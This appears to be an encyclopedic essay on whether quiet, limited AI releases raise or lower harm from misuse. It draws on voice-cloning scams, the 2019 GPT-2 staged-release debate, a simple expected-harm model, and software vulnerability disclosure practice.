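# Capability obscurity: whether quiet, limited AI releases make misuse more harmful

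## What capability obscurity is and how it could raise or lower harm

Capability obscurity is the state in which somebody can use an AI capability, but its likely victims and the institutions that protect them do not know it is possible. The term is not established, but it names an old argument that a trick does more damage when its targets have not heard of it. If so, a developer who gives a powerful system to a few customers and tells no one else may make each misuse more harmful, even though fewer people can misuse it. The opposing argument is that publicity mainly attracts more attackers.

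Capability obscurity is different from "security by obscurity", an older term. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes the older term as the idea that hiding how a system works from attackers protects it, and notes that the security community has pushed back against this idea for decades. Under capability obscurity, it is instead the defenders who don't know what AI systems can do.

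Suppose a scammer uses software to clone a man's voice and calls his mother, crying, to say he has been in an accident and needs $10,000 for bail today. No newspaper has yet written about software that copies voices, so she has no reason to ask a question only her son could answer, and her bank has no reason to hold the transfer. The officer who takes her report will probably write that someone did a good impression of her son. If she had read an article about voice cloning the month before, she might have hung up and called her son's own number.

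Something close to this happened to Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother who testified to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023. According to The Independent's *Mother testifies about fearing her daughter was kidnapped after AI voice scam*, she heard her 15-year-old daughter sobbing on the line, and then a man who wanted $1 million and later lowered the demand to $50,000. A woman who was with her reached the police, who already knew of similar scams. DeStefano was "very sure of her voice" and did not believe the call was a scam until she spoke to her real daughter. The police later told her it was a "prank call" and that they could do nothing. Her case supports the argument only in part, because ignorance let the call work but an explanation partway through did not convince her.

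She lacked recognition, the ability to see that an event could result from a new capability and to act on that. Institutions can lack it too. The recognition lag is the time between the first harmful use of a capability and when those who could defend against it recognize it.

### Who can use it and who knows about it

Discussions of AI release often conflate access, or who may use a system, with awareness, or who learns that it exists and what it can do. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, listed release options in which even full public access comes "with varying degrees of publicity". A system can be publicly available online for a year without most of its potential victims hearing of it.

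A limited release makes a system available only to selected users. In a quiet release, the developer keeps the system's existence or its real capability from the public. In an announced limited release, the developer restricts access but tells the public what the system can do. For example, Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos in April 2026 while saying openly that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*.

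| | Few people know | The public has been told |
|---|---|---|
| **Few can use it** | Clearview AI's face recognition before 2020 | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| **Anyone can use it** | Consumer voice cloning around the start of 2023 | The full GPT-2 language model in November 2019 |

The voice-cloning entry fits least well. Journalists had covered the technology by then and some police had encountered it, so "few" in that entry means few of the people likely to get the call.

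Staged release concerns timing, and it can go with either kind of awareness. Ovadya and Whittlestone define it as releasing systems of increasing power, on a fixed timeline or in response to outside events. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) explains that the intervals let developers watch for malicious use and study possible harms before the next step. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way over nine months of 2019, in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). In OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues hoped that the delay had also given the public time to become a little less trusting of text.

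That second purpose depends on publicity. A staged release that nobody hears about gives the developer time for study but doesn't help the public. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes what societies need as "time and notice". The time can also run out early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights later, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked after 12 days.

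### How ignorance could add to harm

Capability obscurity can raise harm most directly by weakening the victim's own judgement. Impersonation fraud depends on the target not checking, and a person who has never heard of voice cloning doesn't know to check for it. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argued that many defensive tricks, including secrecy, work best against a first attack and lose their value once attackers can probe repeatedly and learn. By the same reasoning, a secret method of attack should work best on people who have never encountered it, and a quiet release keeps more people unaware of it.

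A victim may also recognise a fake and not be believed. In January 2024 a recording spread in suburban Baltimore in which the principal of Pikesville High School, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Lake, reporting for CNN, writes that Eiswert said from the start that the voice was not his and that he suspected AI, yet he went on administrative leave and received threats of violence. In April police announced that the recording was fake and charged a co-worker (CBS News, *School principal was framed using AI-generated racist rant, police say*). Most people had heard of deepfakes by then, so this was not pure obscurity, and Eiswert could at least offer that explanation. (Public awareness also lets a guilty person dismiss a real recording as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.) But the school had no quick way to test his claim, and the three months between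 the recording and the charge show how long recognition can take even when the idea is familiar. Education Week (2024) called the result "an uncertain landscape for educators", with costly investigations and ruined reputations among the possible consequences.

Limited releases can also make detection harder, because people who build detectors need examples of what they are trying to detect. In May 2019, OpenAI published sample outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, partly to help train people and software to spot synthetic text. Biologists made the opposite choice in 2013, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). They reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, but withheld its genetic sequence for fear of misuse. Withholding the sequence delayed a countermeasure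 by sharply limiting the number of groups that could work on one. It also delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed, because the original finding about the antitoxins was contradicted only when other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism.

The slowest way obscurity could raise harm is by weakening political support and funding for defenses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes three ways a society can respond once a capability has spread. It can inhibit dangerous uses, block or soften the first harm, or limit the damage afterwards. All of these cost money, and legislators and companies rarely pay to counter a threat they have not heard of. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that some public concern may be needed before technology platforms prioritize detecting cloned voices or telephone companies make it harder to fake a caller's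 number.

How much an announcement helps defenders depends on what they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this benefit sounding the alarm, and point out that it is redundant when a technology has a single, obvious misuse. The alarm helps most when there are many hidden weaknesses and nobody can guess which one an attacker will use.

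### The attention hazard

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) introduced the term "attention hazard" for the risk of merely drawing attention to a potent idea, even one already in print. He reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker must search widely to find the best one. Public discussion of society's worst vulnerabilities narrows that search for attackers who follow it.

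Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. The public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols suggested to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and Japan went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. These are anecdotes, and we can't know what would have happened without the warnings, but they show that the mechanism is more than theoretical. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* adds statistical evidence from software. It compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed to a limited circle, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets.

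Someone who hears about a method still has much to do before they can use it. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the path to harm into three stages, using voice cloning as their example.

1. **Awareness.** Would-be attackers must notice the capability and believe it would help them. Groups that already edit audio clips for propaganda will notice sooner than others. A scammer may also have to persuade a boss that the new method is worth the cost, and a credible public demonstration makes that easier.
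2. **Deployment.** They must then make it work. That depends on whether they need a machine-learning engineer or can simply run a program, on whether they can reproduce the system from what its makers published, and on whether it slots into something they already do. A phone-scam operation can add a cloned voice without changing much else, and easily faked caller numbers help it along.
3. **Sustained use.** Attackers keep going only if the method pays and they can tell that it pays. If victims or banks catch it easily, they may drop it.

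Publicity mostly affects the first stage, and access affects the second. When Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in live video, had existed for three years, but nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. They thought this made harmful use vastly less likely. They also warned of an "access ratchet", in which a tool becomes much harder to deal with once it is easy to use and has proved profitable for attackers.

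GPT-2's release provided some evidence of attackers stuck at the first stage. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums after the launch and found people discussing misuse, which they attributed to media attention. By mid-May there was less of this discussion, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The researchers could not observe well-resourced groups such as state agencies this way, but those groups are also the least likely to need media coverage to learn what language models can do.

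Publicity helps moderately skilled attackers most. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to find it themselves. Lewis and colleagues reach a similar view. They argue that widely sharing easily found hazardous information adds little risk when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, but that when attackers are many and unskilled, most may never reach even an easy insight on their own.

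### A simple model of the trade-off

Both mechanisms fit into one piece of arithmetic. Expected harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss per success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack from the same four factors. Awareness enters through the chance of success:

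Harm = attackers × attempts each × s × loss per success, where s = s0(1 − e·w)

Here s0 is the chance of fooling a target who doesn't know about the method, w is the share of targets who do know about it, and e is how much knowing reduces the chance of success, from 0 (no reduction) to 1 (complete protection). Publicity raises w and multiplies the number of attackers by a factor k.

In this invented example, 50 attackers make 20 attempts each, and no target knows the method exists. The chance of success against an unaware target, s0, is 0.30, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The 1,000 attempts produce 300 successes and $3.0 million of harm. If publicity then reaches 60% of targets, and knowing about the method cuts the chance of success by 80%, the average chance of success falls to 0.30 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.80), or 0.156.

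| Case | Attackers | Chance of success | Successes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 50 | 0.300 | 300 | $3.00 million |
| Publicity, k = 1 | 50 | 0.156 | 156 | $1.56 million |
| Publicity, k = 1.5 | 75 | 0.156 | 234 | $2.34 million |
| Publicity, k = 2 | 100 | 0.156 | 312 | $3.12 million |
| Publicity, k = 1.5, but e = 0 | 75 | 0.300 | 450 | $4.50 million |

Publicity lowers harm when k is below 1/(1 − e·w), which is about 1.92 here. If knowing does not help, e is zero and the threshold is 1, so publicity can only add harm.

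Most of the disagreement is therefore about e and k. The value of e should be high for tricks and low for brute force, which roughly matches the researcher Hugh Zhang's 2019 distinction between deceptive and destructive technology. A person who knows about cloned voices is better able to doubt a phone call, but knowing about a bomb does not stop the blast. Even for tricks, e is well below 1. A fraud survey by AARP, the American organisation for older people, found that most adults recognise common scam tactics but that exposure remains common. The value of k should count only the attackers whom publicity adds, leaving out those who would have learned of the method anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession.

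Time also matters because secrets rarely last. If the figures in the table are yearly and a quiet capability becomes public after one year anyway, the year of silence saves $120,000 when k is 2 but costs $660,000 when k is 1.5. Silence only delays the extra attackers, and it leaves the targets unprepared in the meantime.

### Harm per attempt, total harm and the announced limited release

Obscurity can raise the harm done by each attempt while lowering the total harm. In the first row of the table, an average attempt does $3,000 of damage. With publicity and k = 2, it does $1,560, but the total is higher because there are twice as many attempts. An experiment that compares warned with unwarned people measures e, but it holds the number of attackers fixed, so it cannot show whether a warning was wise.

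Publicity can also lower total harm while raising it for people who miss the news. If attackers pick targets at random, the 40% whom publicity never reaches suffer 120 of the original 300 successful attacks. At k = 1.5 they suffer 180, which makes them 50% more likely to become victims even though total harm has fallen by more than a fifth. Their risk would rise further if attackers could identify them.

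A developer may be able to avoid part of the trade-off, since w depends on what the public hears while k depends heavily on what attackers can obtain. Announcing a capability while restricting its use could raise w and hold down k. Suppose the only misusers are the same 50 people, who have stolen or abused access, and an announcement adds five more. With w and e as before, harm is about $1.72 million, compared with $3.0 million if the developer stays silent.

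Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives the policy version of this idea. She calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues for using this buffer rather than trying to close off access permanently, because once somebody has reached a given level of AI performance, reaching it again rapidly gets cheaper. A restriction can hold k down for months or perhaps a few years, but a quiet release keeps people without access from using that time to prepare.

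Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that k would stay low even that long. He writes that secrets have an allure, and that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. A company that declares its model too dangerous for general use is publicly saying that the model is powerful, which is what Ovadya and Whittlestone's scammer needs to convince a sceptical boss. Whether that matters depends on how hard the capability is to steal or rebuild.

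## GPT-2 in 2019: the argument that people are safer when they know

One of the most straightforward arguments for publicity came from a dispute over GPT-2 in early 2019. OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a sentence or two in the same style for about a page, though it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

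OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It was not sure that withholding the full model was the right decision, and called it an experiment. It knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first while people discussed the consequences. It also wrote that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online. OpenAI and its critics agreed that people should know about such models, but disagreed about whether people could learn enough without having the model itself.

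In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. By May it had settled on a staged release, and the full model came out on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public model | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
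| August | 774 million | A six-month review and a model contract for sharing unreleased systems |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first announced the two smallest models as having 117 million and 345 million parameters. From May, it also shared the two larger models privately with research partners.

### Zhang's case for telling everyone

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, thought OpenAI had chosen the wrong kind of control. His essay there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, starts from the distinction between destructive and deceptive technology. Destructive technologies, such as atom bombs and engineered viruses, do their damage whatever the victim believes. Zhang accepted heavy restrictions on both the materials and the knowledge needed for them. He added that declining to publish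 would not be enough, because somebody else would make the same discovery within years or even months.

Deceptive technologies, such as deepfakes and photo editing, work by influencing what people believe. Zhang argued that they lose most of their power once the public widely knows such manipulation is possible. Someone who has heard about speech synthesis will be more sceptical of a recording in which Barack Obama speaks Chinese. If that is right, a developer who keeps quiet about the technology helps people who use it to deceive, and should instead publicise its power as widely as possible.

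Zhang supported this with two historical examples. Stalin had his enemies erased from official photographs, and Zhang thought this worked because few people at the time knew that photographs could be altered. When Photoshop later made photo editing available to everyone, people feared widespread abuse. But about thirty years later, Zhang wrote, society had come through "relatively unscathed", and high-school students used the program for pranks. He thought the difference was that everybody knows about Photoshop.

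Zhang argued that OpenAI's paper and blog post did not spread the knowledge well enough because only keen machine-learning practitioners read them. He said that when developers release their code, other people build things that the general public sees, such as thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website of computer-generated faces, and an AI-generated portrait that sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars. Open code also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Zhang trusted OpenAI's claims but expected that other developers would sometimes lie.

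His one concession was that, with a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, a short delay between the paper and the code might stop a fast-moving attacker from striking before the public had absorbed the news. If OpenAI believed GPT-2 was that dangerous, he wanted it to commit to a release date in the near future. OpenAI's eventual schedule was close to this, but the company gave no date in February.

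Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase sample, a story about unicorns, the model named the animals after their "distinctive horn" but also described them as four-horned. This was a reasonable criticism of GPT-2, but his argument about knowledge does not depend on it and is stronger for a model that writes well.

### Zelikman's reply

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, answered in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He agreed that people need to know about a technology to counter it, but he doubted that this knowledge would help as much with text as it had with photographs. He also thought that living with it would be a heavy burden.

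Zelikman's main worry was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some websites. Most of the comments were fakes that researchers could spot because they repeated the same phrases. Paid human writers can vary their wording, but they are slow and cost money. Zelikman expected a model like GPT-2 to produce varied comments with little effort. These comments might contain nothing false about net neutrality but would still mislead readers about how many people held the same view.

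Zhang's distinction has a weakness, because flooding a discussion is only partly deceptive. Zelikman quoted a warning from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, that machine-written prose could "drown out all other speech". A forum with 50 human posts and 5,000 generated ones is hard to use even if every reader knows that most of the posts are generated.

Zelikman compared relying on awareness to telling people who cannot stop a flood to learn to live underwater. If people distrust photographs they can still fall back on what others tell them in words, but he saw no comparable fallback for written language. He considered several ways to adapt:

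- Websites could verify that every user is human. This would end much online anonymity, and people could still sell their verified accounts. Only about 0.1% of Twitter users had verified accounts at the time.
- People could listen only to those they already trust. That would harden echo chambers, and it could not work on a forum where strangers talk to each other.
- Everyone could write longer and more complex posts, which GPT-2 handled badly. Few people want to write an essay whenever they comment on something, and Zelikman thought later models might manage essays too.

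The simple model of harm given earlier leaves out these losses, since it counts only successful attacks. In its invented example, publicity that attracted no new attackers saved $1.44 million. If the same publicity reached a million people and each lost $2 worth of time doubting genuine messages, the $2 million loss would exceed the savings.

Zelikman also acknowledged that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from such a model, could easily pay to build one. He expected a copy online within a few months whatever OpenAI did. Withholding GPT-2 could therefore do little against the most capable abusers. He still defended the decision, mainly because it gave lawmakers some time to respond and because a flat refusal to release the model would get more of their attention than a promise to release it later.

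In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, Howard estimated that copying the model would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000. A foreign government planning to interfere in an election could afford that, but a small organisation trying to detect and answer the propaganda might not. He thought the wider community would be better at defence than any single lab, and that the tools would stay "abstract and mysterious" to people who could not try them. He also welcomed a few months of warning, and did not conclude whether the model should be released. He wrote that release would bring malicious use sooner, but withholding the model would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

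Zelikman and Howard agreed that restriction would not stop a rich attacker. They disagreed about whether everyone else, if given the model, would do more to defend against its misuse or more to add to it.

### How well the historical examples hold up

Zhang's claim about Photoshop is hard to test because he gave no measure of harm, and there is no otherwise similar society in which photo editing spread without people hearing of it. His phrase "relatively unscathed" also leaves out harms that awareness does little to prevent. Every editor of a scientific journal knows that images can be doctored, but editors cannot tell which ones are, and journals have had to retract papers as a result. Sexual composites can humiliate the person in them even when no viewer believes they are real.

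The difficulty of faking photographs explains the Photoshop record about as well as Zhang's explanation does. For most of those thirty years, a convincing fake took skill and perhaps an hour or more of work, and that limited the number of fakes regardless of what the public knew. Text generators remove most of that work, which is why Zelikman thought the comparison was weak.

The Stalin example supports Zhang even less. Ignorance may have helped the retouched photographs persuade people, but Stalin also controlled the press and the police. A Soviet citizen who remembered the missing man, and so knew the picture was false, had nowhere to publish that fact and could expect arrest for trying. Recognition, as used here, includes being able to act on what one sees, so telling people about a technique gives them only part of it.

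Zhang's argument suits speech synthesis and photographs in at least one respect, because a person who knows they can be faked can wait for confirmation before believing a startling recording or picture. Readers already know that written statements can be false. GPT-2 made it easier for one person to sound like many, and a warning about that is harder to apply to a single paragraph.

Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, ran a direct test in October 2019, eight months after OpenAI's announcement. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes how he used the smallest GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change in Idaho to Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments on the official website. Weiss afterwards identified them to the agency and withdrew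 them.

He then asked 108 people to classify a sample of the comments as human-written or machine-written. All of them had passed a screening test with more obvious examples, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. They were right 49.63% of the time, which is about chance. They knew that a machine could write such comments and that some of the ones they were reading were fake. In the earlier model's terms, w was 1 and e, for this task, was about zero.

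Weiss had made the task harder by choosing roughly the better half of the comments he reviewed, and the comments were short, but a real attacker could do the same. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he had been studying how advocacy groups influence legislation when he realised how easily bots could flood the comment pages. He proposed that websites use CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. These work just as well if the public has never heard of GPT-2, but the people who run the website need to know about the threat and act on it. Federal agencies had two warnings by then, from OpenAI and from the flood of fake comments in 2017, yet the Medicaid site accepted all 1,001 of Weiss's comments. News coverage of a language model may not reach whoever manages a Medicaid comment page, or may not persuade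 them to change it.

### Whether an announcement can do the work of a release

Zhang expected a blog post to reach only specialists, but OpenAI's refusal to release the model became news. Howard wrote that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by GPT-2, and that the broader community recognized some of the dangers only when OpenAI demonstrated them, although he had been warning about such models for a while. More people may have heard that computers could now write plausible paragraphs than if OpenAI had released the code as usual.

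The public heard a less accurate account. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, but academic researchers had no access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to this choice later that month. It cited a headline about bracing for "the robot apocalypse", and complained that OpenAI had published a bulleted list of general risks instead of a serious assessment. Independent researchers could not check whether the risks were real or work on reducing them. EFF also rejected OpenAI's use of the computer security term "responsible disclosure", because OpenAI had set no date for making the model public and no software company could fix the problem in the meantime.

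The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* partly blamed OpenAI's email to journalists. About half of the email concerned GPT-2 and half the ethics of releasing models in general, and many reporters merged the two. OpenAI said it was unsure whether GPT-2 was safe and had not meant to suggest that it knew the model was dangerous.

A crude headline might be enough for Zhang's purposes, since readers need only a rough idea of what is possible to become more suspicious. But researchers cannot use a newspaper article to measure how convincing a model is or to train a detector on its output. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics full access, and from May OpenAI partly did so by sharing the larger models with selected partners. Four research institutions then studied how readily people believed the text, how extremists might use it, what biases it had and whether software could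 detect it.

Ordinary people also did not need the largest model to see what such systems could do. In May, a developer named Adam King put one of the smaller public versions on a website, TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could try it. Zhang was probably right that people learn more from trying a system than from reading about one, but a website that runs a weaker model provides much of that experience without giving attackers a copy of the strongest version.

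### Replication, and what OpenAI's monitoring found

The restriction on the full model lasted about six months in practice. In late August, before OpenAI released its largest version, two master's students at Brown University published their own model of the same size. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that the computing, which Google donated, cost about $50,000, and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of their tests. The students had no previous experience with language modelling and adapted most of their code from Grover, another laboratory's text generator. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text.

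Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought the staged release had achieved little because the work was so easy to copy, though she saw some value in the precedent it set.

The delay still had some effect. OpenAI reported in its six-month follow-up, published a few days before the students' release, that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 and that none had released a full-size version. Some other laboratories had adopted similar staged releases. Their cooperation kept the model from the general public for half a year, but it could not prevent a government or a company from building one privately. Cost also soon stopped being a barrier. By 2024, according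 to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), anyone could train a comparable model for about $20.

OpenAI and its partners used the time to measure how much harm the model might do. In one group of readers surveyed by Cornell University researchers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, described in OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extra training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for several extremist ideologies.

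OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use without human judgement and other evidence. In August it had suggested that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, because most text online was still genuine. If a website receives 100,000 genuine posts a day and its detector wrongly flags 5% of them, it will make 5,000 false accusations a day.

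The August review reported no malicious use of GPT-2, though programmers had already built useful products with it, such as a tool that completes code. In November OpenAI wrote that it had still seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so, and no case of anyone doing it. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that media coverage had prompted people to discuss misuse. Those people apparently went no further, so in this case the attention hazard produced no visible attacks.

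This is weak evidence that the model was safe. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and its monitoring would have missed a campaign of fake comments that nobody detected. The November finding also appeared on the day OpenAI released the full model, so it mostly describes months in which the public had only smaller versions. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that when the company later sold access to stronger models, misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This weakens the case for publicity as a defence, because a warning about fake news does not prepare people for a different kind of abuse.

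People who worked at OpenAI in 2019 have since disagreed with the company about what the episode showed. In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led policy research there, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, took a third view in a retrospective that Willison quotes. He thought that well-founded forecasts of AI risks generally come true, but that forecasters are often wrong about when, at what scale and how severely.

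The lack of visible harm fits all of these views. Publicity may have made readers warier, as Zhang would expect, or the restriction may have held attackers back until the excitement faded. The simplest explanation, and probably the main one, is that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be worth using for spam. A model this weak would probably have done little damage under any release plan. OpenAI also publicised the model and restricted it at the same time, so we cannot separate the effects of the two.

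## Software vulnerabilities: what disclosure rules and their results show

OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where researchers have argued for decades about when to tell the public that a program has a flaw. Disclosure warns people at risk from the flaw but can also help attackers, so the dispute resembles the one over GPT-2. Unlike participants in the GPT-2 debate, security researchers have records of real attacks from before and after flaws became public.

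### From locksmiths to a 90-day deadline

People argued about disclosing security flaws long before computers existed. During the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two of the most trusted locks in Britain, one of which had defied public challengers for decades. Some people thought that discussing such weaknesses would teach burglars how to exploit them. A treatise on locks, edited by Charles Tomlinson in 1853 and drawing on Hobbs's material, argued that burglars already knew far more than anyone could teach them, so discussion would give them little new, and that honest owners needed the facts to protect themselves.

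From the 1990s, programmers had the same argument on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Many contributors favoured full disclosure, publishing a flaw's details to everyone at once, whether or not a patch (corrected code) existed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, note that some posts included working attack code. According to Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, supporters of full disclosure counted on the resulting attacks to make companies write patches faster.

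Coordinated disclosure was the compromise, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and the public later. For over a decade, Google's researchers let the maker choose when to publish. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now gives makers 90 days, then publishes the flaw whether or not they have fixed it.

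The deadline makes sense only if waiting is dangerous. If only the finder and the maker know about a flaw, the maker can take its time. Project Zero argues that attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws that its own researchers report. A RAND Corporation study, described in *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, which are software flaws that their makers don't yet know about. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, and outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a given year. At that rate, the chance of someone else finding a particular flaw during a 90-day wait is only about 1.4%. But RAND could count only the rediscoveries that became public, and attackers who find a flaw seldom announce it.

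### One disclosure, step by step

A typical Project Zero report now goes through these stages:

| Time | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The team sends the maker a detailed technical report | The maker and a small group at Google learn everything |
| About day 7 | The team lists the maker, the product and the deadline on a public page | Everyone can learn that a flaw exists, but not what it is |
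| By day 90 | The maker releases a patch | Users receive an update, and skilled attackers can work out the flaw from the changed code |
| 30 days after the patch | The team publishes its full report | Defenders, other researchers and less skilled attackers learn the details |
| Day 90, if there is no patch | The team publishes its full report anyway | Everyone learns the details, including users who cannot yet fix the flaw |

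The 30 days after a patch give users time to install it. A maker that has nearly finished a patch on day 90 can have another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days in total. Google Project Zero made ten exceptions in 2,103 cases, including one of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors.

Software makers usually meet the 90-day deadline. Of the 2,131 flaws subject to it up to July 2025, Google's team published 95 (4.5%) before users could get a fix. The team also reports that one maker's response became 40% faster over seven years. These are Google's own figures. There is also no comparison group, so part of the improvement may have come from companies taking security more seriously in general.

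The team argues that publishing an unfixed flaw hardly changes what attackers can do. Its reports usually describe only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another flaw to use in its place. This argument is plausible for difficult attacks on phones and browsers but less convincing for simple design mistakes. The team itself says that attackers may wait for flaws that need little extra work.

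### Announcing a flaw without describing it

The public listing in the first week is new. Willis (2025) announced it on 29 July 2025 as a trial for Project Zero and Big Sleep, a flaw-finding collaboration with Google DeepMind. Willis describes the notice as an alert, and the team holds back technical details, attack code and anything else it thinks would help someone find the flaw.

Its main audience is companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker may fix its software and pass the fix to phone makers, but a phone's owner remains exposed until the phone maker builds the fix into an update and the owner installs it. Willis calls the phone maker's part of this delay the upstream patch gap. A phone maker that sees its chip supplier on the list can ask about the fix and plan for it.

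Project Zero normally refuses to send its full reports to such companies because it has seen private sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The trial instead gives everyone a little information, which raises awareness while giving almost no access.

Most people can do little with that information. For example, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Mac owners who read this can only install updates when they arrive, as they should anyway. Willis argues that the notices will not help attackers because everybody already assumes that complex software has flaws. For the same reason, most potential victims learn nothing new from them. By contrast, a mother who learns that software can copy her son's voice has learned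 something surprising and can agree on a family password that evening.

Willis concedes that the trial may bring unwelcome attention to makers whose fixes no other companies are waiting for. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the trial. The team was still adding entries to its list of reports in November 2026, but the list alone is not enough to tell whether patches now reach phones sooner.

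### How long secret attacks last

Secret attacks are hard to study because nobody records them as attacks at the time. Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the security company Symantec, solved this by looking backwards. Since February 2008 Symantec had recorded the programs that people downloaded to 11 million computers, with their owners' consent. The records covered about 300 million files, both harmless and malicious. The researchers took flaws that had since become public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched the old records for the earliest download of each file. If the download came before the flaw's disclosure, they counted the flaw as a zero-day. (They use the word for any flaw the public doesn't know about, even if the maker does.)

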